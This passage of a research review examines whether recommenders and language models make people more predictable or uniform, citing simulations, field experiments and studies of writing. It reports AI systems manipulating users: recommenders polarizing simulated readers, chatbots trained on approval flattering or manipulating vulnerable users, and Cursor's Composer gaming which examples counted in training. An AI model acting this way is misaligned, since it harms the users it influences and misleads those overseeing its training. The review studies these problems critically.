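Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built Russell's incentive into a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle. Each item also has a direction, and users engage more with items whose direction is close to their preference. Users choose partly at random, and how consistently they pick matching items depends on their preference. The consistency parameter peaks at 4 for preferences at 270° and has a lower peak of 1 at 80°.

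A hand calculation from this rule gives a user who sees an even spread of items an average engagement of 0.86 at 270° and 0.45 at 80°, where 1 is a perfect match. The user's choices also have about 0.8 nats less entropy at 270° than at 80°. A recommender rewarded for engagement therefore gains if it can move users to 270°, where their choices are more predictable.

The simulation assumes that people's preferences drift towards tastes they expect their feed to satisfy, and that people expect future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. All the users' preferences started near 130°, closer to the less predictable position. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over ten steps moved them away from there and concentrated them in the more predictable region. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, moved them the same way but less strongly.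 Total engagement was 7.49 with the ten-step recommender and 5.71 with the short-sighted one.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setup so that a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that recommenders in other settings may not. They also mention reasons to shift preferences that are unrelated to predictability. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, or people with strong tastes may use it more.

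Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested a political version. A recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others.

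In the model, each article from the opposing side makes users with a political leaning more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption is loosely based on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. If every right-wing article raised the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing articles by a fifth, four would be enough to reach the maximum. The recommender would then average about 20 clicks from 30 articles, compared with 12 if it showed only left-wing articles from the start. The one-fifth figure is chosen here for illustration, since the model requires only that the click rate increase on average.

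The recommender learned this strategy. In the first quarter of a session, it mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to find out what they liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarize the centrist, who was immune to the effect in the model. It also used the strategy on users it hadn't been trained on.

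However, a cruder recommender did almost as well by choosing sources at random for the first third of a session and then staying with the one that had earned the most clicks per article. Platforms might therefore lose little by giving up deliberate polarization, although the cruder recommender also polarized some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that repeated training runs still led to the manipulative strategy even though the system could have earned a similar reward without it.

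Predictability matters less to this result than to Carroll and colleagues' simulation. When a "moderate left" user's click rate on left-wing articles rises from 30% to 50%, the entropy of each click rises from 0.61 to 0.69 nats. It then falls to 0.56 nats as the click rate reaches 75%. The recommender gains from the whole increase, including the rise from 30% to 50%, which makes the user harder to predict.

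### What people watch and listen to

Most of the evidence from real platforms is about variety, which researchers can measure for each person or for everybody together. Suppose two viewers each split their time evenly between comedies and thrillers. If personal recommendations lead one to watch only comedies and the other only thrillers, the entropy of each viewer's choices falls from 0.69 nats to 0, but the overall mix stays the same. Researchers who measure only the overall mix would miss this change.

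*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Netflix withheld improvements to its recommender from a control group. The experiment isolates the effect of better recommendations on how far viewing concentrates on a few titles. The control group kept the older recommender, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having recommendations at all. Concentration across all viewers also doesn't measure how varied one person's viewing is.

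*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to estimate how viewing would change under other recommendation systems. Replacing the current recommender with random suggestions would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly increase the overall diversity of viewing. Simpler recommendation algorithms would make viewing less diverse. These results count against the idea that a good recommender must narrow consumption. But they come from a model of viewers' choices rather than an experiment, and they don't show whether viewers' tastes changed over the years. Showing a title to an average user triples the probability that they watch it, so the platform does influence what people watch.

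*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an older experiment at Spotify that compared personalized podcast recommendations with recommendations of podcasts popular among similar users. Personalization increased podcast listening by about 29% and reduced the diversity of what each person listened to by about 12% on average, while diversity across all listeners rose by about 6%. People's listening therefore became more different from one another's as it narrowed, which is close to the example of the two viewers. The experiment didn't show whether the listeners' preferences had changed or only the options they noticed.

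A comparison at a single moment can also hide a trend. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates a cycle in which people's choices become training data and the retrained recommender influences their next choices. At the end of the simulation, people who relied more on recommendations sometimes seemed to have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But when the researchers held this reliance constant and followed people over time, individual variety fell with every recommender and dataset they tested. Because the users' choices were simulated, the result is useful for deciding how to measure real users but isn't evidence about their behavior. It also shows that narrowing can happen without planning or a reward for predictability, much like the accidental path on the grid.

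Political attitudes seem harder to change than viewing habits. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site that resembled YouTube. They gave participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations and found little effect on their opinions about policy. This is evidence against strong short-term versions of Russell's claim, but it doesn't rule out the slow effects his argument depends on, which come from hundreds of small nudges a day over a long period.

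No experiment described here measured whether months of a platform's recommendations make a person easier for it to predict than they would otherwise have been, which is what Russell's claim is about. Platforms could estimate this effect by giving some users a different recommender for a year and then showing all users the same items for a week. If one group's clicks were easier to predict in that week, with equally good data on both groups, the recommender would be the likely cause.

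### Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot can influence people through conversation, and companies can train it on whether users approve of its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training with simulated users played by other language models. Some of these users gave high ratings to harmful answers, such as encouragement of self-destructive behaviour, and the chatbot learned to give such answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest.

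Average behaviour would therefore be a poor safety check. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. These measures sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The reward was approval, and the study didn't measure whether users became easier to predict. It supports the general claim that systems can exploit influence over people to gain reward, but not the specific claim about predictability.

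A milder form of the problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

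Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) then tested how flattery affects people, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would therefore reward flattery, which influences users in ways they might not want if they understood them. The experiments measured short-term effects and don't show that the chatbots had learned to change people in order to get better ratings later.

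### When a more predictable person is a wronged person

People often become more predictable in ways that nobody would object to. Someone takes up running every morning, or drivers solve a coordination problem by all keeping to the same side of the road. A child who used to guess at 7 × 8 learns to answer 56 every time, so the entropy of the answer falls to zero. The left-wing reader whom a recommender polarizes may also become more predictable, but most people would say that the recommender has wronged them. A fall in entropy can't explain this difference, because it occurs in all these cases.

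Making people less predictable can also wrong them. A shop might make a customer dissatisfied with products they already like so that they keep trying new ones. If the customer would rather have been left alone, the extra variety doesn't make up for the interference.

Another test is whether the person's preferences are better satisfied after the change, but the answer depends on which preferences count. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) asks whether a machine should serve the person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average over time. Russell notes that people must be able to acquire preferences, because newborns don't have those of adults. He also warns that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this with the way culture and propaganda make people comply with those in power.

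Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which the machine should learn and maximize. Carroll, Foote and colleagues instead model a reward function that can change over time, including in response to the machine's actions. They compare eight definitions of how a machine should act and find that each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be useful.

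In a made-up example, the person who eats the two dishes rates each way of living out of ten, once before the assistant influences them and once after it has steered them for a year.

| | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Varied dinners | 6 | 3 |
| Dish A every evening | 4 | 9 |

If the machine maximizes satisfaction by the preferences the person ends up with, it will steer the person, who then scores 9 instead of 6. If it uses the person's original preferences, it will leave the person alone, because steering would score 4 by those preferences and leaving the person alone scores 6. If it may act only when the person would approve both before and after the change, it will also leave the person alone.

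The same numbers could be a child's ratings of free afternoons and violin practice, in place of the dishes in the rows, before and after several years of lessons. A machine that always followed the original preferences would never teach the violin, and one that always followed the later preferences would make the person eat dish A. No rule based only on these ratings can allow the lessons and forbid the steering.

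A workable standard therefore has to consider how the change came about. The child's parents can explain why they think lessons are worthwhile, and the child can judge the music for herself and later give it up. The runner chose the habit. Drivers can see what the shared rule is, and they benefit from it because everyone else follows it too. The recommender showed the reader articles he would dislike in order to influence his later clicks, without his knowledge or consent. He would probably object if he found out.

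This last test, whether people would still accept an influence once they understood it, is the most useful of these, but it isn't decisive because a strong enough influence could also change what people are willing to accept. The test is more reliable if people can go without the system for a while before answering, or if they agreed in advance to the kind of change involved. A person who asks the assistant to help them stop eating B has given it a reason to make their dinners more predictable. If they can still order B when they change their mind, the loss of variety is no reason to think they have been wronged.

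### Penalties and baselines

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a practical remedy that doesn't require a full theory of good influence. Before deploying a recommender, a company would use past data to predict how it would shift people's preferences, and penalize shifts that differ too much from ones considered safe. They tested two standards of safety, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The items a user chooses should score well by these standards as well as by the user's preferences at the time.

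The table shows the results when the researchers gave the recommenders access to the true rules of the simulation. Higher numbers are better.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
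| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty kept users much closer to both standards. The high total is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize it. However, the result doesn't depend much on weighting the three measures equally. If engagement has a weight of 1, the penalized long-term recommender has the best total of the four whenever the other two measures each have a weight above about 0.23.

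The penalized recommender got 30% less engagement than the unpenalized long-term recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that competes for attention may not accept that loss without outside pressure. The loss was only about 8% compared with the unpenalized short-sighted recommender, so a company that had never optimized for the long term would give up much less.

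On a real platform, nobody knows the true rules by which preferences change, so the company would have to learn a model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalized recommender still scored higher, with a true total of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the harmful one. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the harmful recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value, so a company that approved any recommender above a fixed score might have let it through. The method also has to assume that the company knows how preferences lead to choices, because different preferences can produce the same clicks.

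No baseline is free of influence. In the simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, mostly towards the less predictable position at 80°. Carroll and colleagues call these shifts "natural", but they admit that random recommendations only roughly approximate how preferences would change if people had full access to the content and full control over their own development. Random choice makes even less sense as a baseline for the dinner assistant, because few people would regard random meals as their natural diet. Using initial preferences as the baseline instead would penalize every change, including those that people make for good reasons.

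Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related remedy, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. Changing the user would then bring no extra reward. But if the user became interested in politics for their own reasons, the recommender would keep serving their old tastes. Updating the user model from new clicks would solve that problem but restore the incentive to influence the user. To avoid both problems, the designers would have to distinguish changes in the user's interests that the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway.

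Designers could also make the recommender short-sighted, which removes its incentive to plan changes in the user, such as by showing disliked articles now to get more clicks later. But a short-sighted recommender can still change users without planning to. The one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shifted people's preferences, and repeated retraining can narrow what people consume without any foresight. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that long-term planning might serve other parties, such as content creators, while a short-sighted component represents the user. But creators could also benefit from changing the audience's tastes, so their part of the system might learn to manipulate users too.

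Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. But the evidence is misleading if the machine has already influenced the behaviour, as with the assistant that inferred that someone preferred dish B from dinner choices it had influenced. The machine would have to give such choices less weight, or occasionally offer the other dish again and see which one the person chooses.

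## Language models and the text people write

A language model learns to predict text, and people then publish, repeat and act on what it writes. Training on a fixed body of text doesn't reward a model for influencing anyone, but developers train each generation of models on newer text, some of which earlier models wrote or influenced. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that this feedback could turn a passive predictor into something like an active inference agent, which reduces its prediction error partly by changing the world.

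### From output to training data

In their account, training is the model's perception, because the model takes in text and adjusts to predict it better. Its outputs are its actions, which affect the world when people put them on web pages, carry out plans that a chatbot suggested, or feed them into other software. Someone who learns a concept from a chatbot may also think and write about it differently. Some of these changes appear in later text, so when developers train a new model on that text, the old model has altered what the new one observes.

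Kulveit and colleagues thought that this loop was mostly open in 2023. An animal immediately sees the effect of moving its limbs, whereas developers trained a new model about once a year, and little of what a model did after its release reached its successor. In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan objected that a model already reads its own output every time it adds a word to an answer. Kulveit agreed that this closes a loop while the model is running. But it doesn't normally change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the model formed most of its picture of the world during training, which had no such loop.

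The paper lists three ways a model's outputs could feed back into training. This feedback loop is tighter if the feedback arrives sooner, if successive models share more of their weights, and if the model's own interactions make up more of its training data. The loop is loosest when people post a model's outputs online and developers don't filter them out of the next training set. It is tighter when developers fine-tune on users' conversations, and tightest with continuous online learning, in which outputs and users' responses update the model directly.

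Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough for a later one to identify with an earlier one. Kulveit told Filan that models from other companies often call themselves ChatGPT, apparently because the web contains so many conversations with it. If he is right about the cause, published outputs reach later models, but a model may identify with a competitor's product instead of its own predecessor.

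### Pulling text toward the model

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a companion post that sets out mostly Kulveit's ideas, gives an example of how training could favour computations that influence what people write. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from it, and some repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model contains or rediscovers the computation that produced the explanation, training will strengthen that computation because it now predicts the text well. The post concludes that training will select computations that have made written text more like what they produce.

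This can happen without the model wanting anything. The post argues that training moves the model closer to the text while the model's use moves the text closer to the model. It also gives a confidence level for each part of the argument. It labels the claim that a language model can act on the world of text "Confident, borderline obvious", the claim that the loop will close "Moderately confident", and the predicted consequences, including the world moving closer to the model, "Speculative".

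The formula example shows that training keeps patterns that have spread, but not that it favors a pattern because spreading it makes text easier to predict. Ordinary training uses a fixed set of text and never compares it with what people would have written if the earlier model had explained the formula differently. For training to favor patterns for that reason, something would have to compare models that had each influenced their own data, as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

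Text can move closer to a model's predictions and still become harder to predict. Suppose writers choose "big" over "large" 90% of the time, but a model gives "big" a probability of only 70%. The model's average surprisal is then 0.44 nats. If the writers imitated the model until they too used "big" 70% of the time, its probabilities would be exactly right, but its average surprisal would rise to 0.61 nats because the writers' choices would vary more. Imitation copies the model's mix of words, whereas selection for low prediction error would favour writers who always chose "big".

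In the interview, Kulveit said that an active inference system with no built-in preferences "would basically try to make its environment more predictable". He thinks that living things have fixed expectations that prevent this, and that a model trained only on prediction lacks them. Such a model might move reality only slightly closer to what it had learned, he thinks. Later tuning gives the model some fixed expectations about what a helpful assistant would say. These could influence how other people write, which he compares to the worry that chatbots will spread their makers' politics.

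Filan doubted that these expectations are deeply ingrained, since anyone can undo the safety tuning of a very large model for less than $100. Kulveit agreed that they work differently from the fixed expectations of humans. But very few users retrain the model they talk to, so even shallow tuning can affect what many people read.

### How closed the loop is in 2026

Text generated by language models can enter the training data of later models when it is published on the web. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk* reports a 2025 study of 900,000 English-language web pages by the marketing software company Ahrefs. About 2.5% of the pages were purely AI-generated, and 71.7% mixed human and AI writing. The study counted pages rather than words, so it doesn't show how much of the text came from a model. Still, a developer who trains on recent web pages can hardly avoid such text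 without filtering.

Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do AI model releases keep coming?"), reports that researchers at AI companies also deliberately use models to generate training data. This data goes directly from one model to its successor, so it can narrow the range of what models write without changing people's habits. ITPro's article describes a related danger, model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated data lose quality with each generation. Some researchers think the most alarming forecasts of collapse assume conditions that developers can easily avoid.

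Companies now release models much more often than once a year. By Sullivan's count, Anthropic released a leading model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and has released one every 26 days since. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. However, many of these releases are cheaper or repackaged versions of existing models, and the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed during the year. Companies therefore release models more often than they train new ones on fresh text.

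Companies can train models on conversations from many consumer products. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It excludes business and API customers by default. If people who have opted out rate an answer, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a similar choice for its consumer plans, including coding sessions, but not for commercial customers. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a switch from opt-in to opt-out.

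These policies do not specify how much conversations contribute to training or what the models learn from them. A developer could train a model to predict what users will type next, or only to give answers users like. Predicting users' messages would be closer to the loop Kulveit and colleagues describe, because more predictable messages would lower the model's error.

Most deployed models don't learn continuously. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers tune a model in large chunks before deployment, and that praising it in a chat doesn't change its weights. Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to lead to continuous learning, and some people are calling for it. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, complains that AI companies spend 30–50% of their computing power serving users,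 which currently does almost nothing to improve the models.

The coding company Cursor is an exception. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and uses them to retrain the model. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The loop is tight by all three of Kulveit and colleagues' standards. But the training maximizes a reward instead of minimizing prediction error, so it doesn't directly reward Composer for making programmers' behaviour easier to predict.

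Composer did learn to influence which of its actions counted in training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, which is plausible for code that either works or doesn't. The argument is weaker for advice or conversation, because training on approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate the people who rate it.

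### Experiments on ideas and stories

People can become more alike by using language models, even when the models are not retrained. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors with or without AI help. The metaphors as a group became less varied when the AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people had the ideas and the AI only polished the wording.

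The researchers measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each metaphor's embedding with the average of the others and counted greater similarity as less variety. Much of the evidence on this question comes from some version of this method.

The ideas that models produce by themselves are also less varied than people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares people's ideas with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 across five datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in every dataset, by between 0.38 and 5.5 standard deviations, so the gap apparently depends heavily on the task. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as GPT-4 essays did.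 These comparisons show that models produce a narrow range of ideas, but people who use a chatbot can still reject or rewrite what it gives them.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes experiments in which people used ChatGPT for tasks such as choosing gifts and designing toys. Judges rated their ideas as more creative than those of people who worked without it, but the ideas as a group were less diverse. In the toy task, the most extreme case, only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working without it.

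The best-known experiment, by Doshi and Hauser, found a smaller effect in short stories. Stories by writers who had seen one AI-generated idea were 0.56 standard deviations more alike than stories by unassisted writers. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalysed the experiment's 293 stories with three other embedding models and found effects of 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on the same measure. The AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and differences in length can distort such measures. After controlling for length, the effect with one embedding model was 0.21 standard deviations, too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.06).

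The reanalysis also shows that the method is fragile. Some researchers subtract the average embedding from every text and rescale the results to equal length. Doing this reversed the finding, making the AI-assisted stories look more varied. Liu and Shu explain that those stories were close to the average, so subtracting it left only small differences, which the rescaling magnified. A measure without rescaling recovered the original effect. Since Doshi and Hauser assigned writers to the conditions at random, the effect is probably real for these stories, but its size depends on the measure.

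### Speech and writing before and after 2022

Experiments last an hour or so, but any effect on the language would take years to appear. The clearest change so far is in vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. The researchers attributed the increase to ChatGPT by comparing the words' frequency with a synthetic control, an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT. In writing, word frequencies in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts imply that people processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts with a language model.

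Evidence from unscripted speech is more ambiguous. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds that speakers' word choices have "moderately and selectively" converged with those of language models. But the study had no comparison that could show what would have happened without the models, and some of the words were already becoming more common before 2022. The paper suggests that models may amplify changes already under way.

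The spread of words that a model uses often shows the model's influence, but it doesn't necessarily make language more uniform. Suppose 1% of speakers say "delve into" and the rest say "explore". If the share who say "delve into" rises to 30%, the entropy of the choice increases from 0.06 to 0.61 nats. Language becomes less varied only if one form starts to displace the others. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) describes a possible case in answers from an online course. After ChatGPT's release, "recommendation system" became four times as common, while "recommender system" fell to 15% of its earlier frequency. If students had used the two terms equally often before, "recommendation system" would now account for 96% of their combined uses. The study couldn't establish the cause.

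The answers also contained fewer different words relative to their length. But they had become longer, and this ratio tends to fall with length even when a writer's vocabulary stays the same, because longer texts repeat common words more often.

Differences between groups of writers may be fading too. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts and found weaker traces after language models became common. When the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts, the traces weakened further, even in recent abstracts. They treat the rewriting result as an upper limit on the effect, because many authors don't use a model and others use it only for parts of a text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes a larger study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that the writing became simpler and more alike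 while the content stayed largely the same.

Liu and Shu give the strongest reason to be cautious about such findings. An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu re-examined the 6.06 million comments and found that the similarity score mostly tracked comment length. When they cut the same comments to different lengths, the score was higher at 150 words than at 10 by eight times the reported change. Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, they found no significant difference.

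Liu and Shu got a similar result from 575,000 answers on eight Stack Exchange sites. After adjusting for length, they found no sign that answers on two large technical sites had become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Without the adjustment, similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations, but the answers had also become longer, and random answers of matching length showed an even larger increase in similarity.

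Liu and Shu's Reddit result is stronger evidence against a change specific to conservatives than against a general drift. All four groups of commenters were more alike after 2022 than the 2021–2022 trend predicted, by 2.1 to 3.2 standard deviations, even after adjusting for length. Liu and Shu don't attribute this to ChatGPT, and they warn that their statistical test finds spurious shifts too often. The comments also show that people can converge without AI, since the measured distance between left-wing and right-wing comments on the conservative forum fell by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022.

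Other studies may have the same problem. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measured uniformity with embeddings and judged ten to have at least a medium risk of this error. Six of the ten were among the 12 studies that compared different periods. Someone would have to check the data from those studies to find out whether their results hold.

### Three explanations of uniformity

If people's writing is becoming more alike, one explanation is that many people use the same tool. Researchers call heavy reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", a term that *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) traces to work on the harms of correlated decisions. Another explanation is that developers tune models on people's ratings, which narrows the models' output toward a style that raters like. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues suggests a third, that the training loop selects for text that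 models can predict. All three could be true, but they imply different responses to the same changes.

| Change | Many people share a tool | Tuning narrows the outputs | The loop selects for predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use a wider range of models | Variety recovers | Little change if developers tune all the models alike | The effect weakens, because each model influences less of the text |
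| Developers tune less on ratings | Little change | Variety recovers | The effect continues |
| Developers keep text influenced by models out of training | No change | No change | The effect stops growing |

A study of 52,000 chess players, described in *AI and jobs*, gives some support to the shared-tool explanation. Feedback from AI analysis improved the players' game but made their openings more alike. Players who want to win have a reason to adopt the same good moves, whatever happens to the program's training data. In writing, however, a shared product can't be the whole explanation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which people's writing converged in style even when they used models from different companies. Those models may resemble each other because developers train them on much of the same text and tune them in similar ways.

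There is more direct evidence that tuning matters, at least for vocabulary. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the design of the models, the way they split up words and their training data don't explain why they overuse words like "delve". The pattern fits learning from human feedback, and a later experiment with one of Meta's Llama models linked the overuse to that step more directly. These findings explain why models favour certain words, but not how much people's own range of words or ideas has narrowed as a result.

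None of the studies described here isolates selection for predictability. The experiments on stories and ideas can't, because nobody retrains the model on what the participants write. The studies of speech and published text cover years when developers trained later models on some of what people wrote, but a few years of data can't separate the effect of selection from the effects of people using the same tools and of how the models were tuned.

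Growing uniformity from one model generation to the next wouldn't by itself show selection either, as another hand calculation illustrates. Suppose people write "help" 70% of the time and "assist" 30%, and the latest model writes a quarter of each new training set. If the model reproduces these shares, they stay the same. But suppose tuning makes it exaggerate the more common word, by squaring both shares and rescaling them to add up to 100%. It then writes "help" 84% of the time at first. If people keep their old habits, the share of "help" in the training text rises gradually and settles at 75%. If people instead imitate the mix in the latest training text, the share passes 95% in the ninth generation and keeps rising. Exaggeration and imitation cause all of this narrowing, and nothing selects models for making text predictable.

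Researchers could separate these effects by training two series of small models, each used by its own group of writers. In the first version of the experiment, each series would learn from its own group's text. In the second, each would learn from the other group's text. Exaggeration and imitation should narrow the writing in both versions. A series can benefit from its own influence only in the first version, so more narrowing there than in the second would be evidence of selection through the loop.
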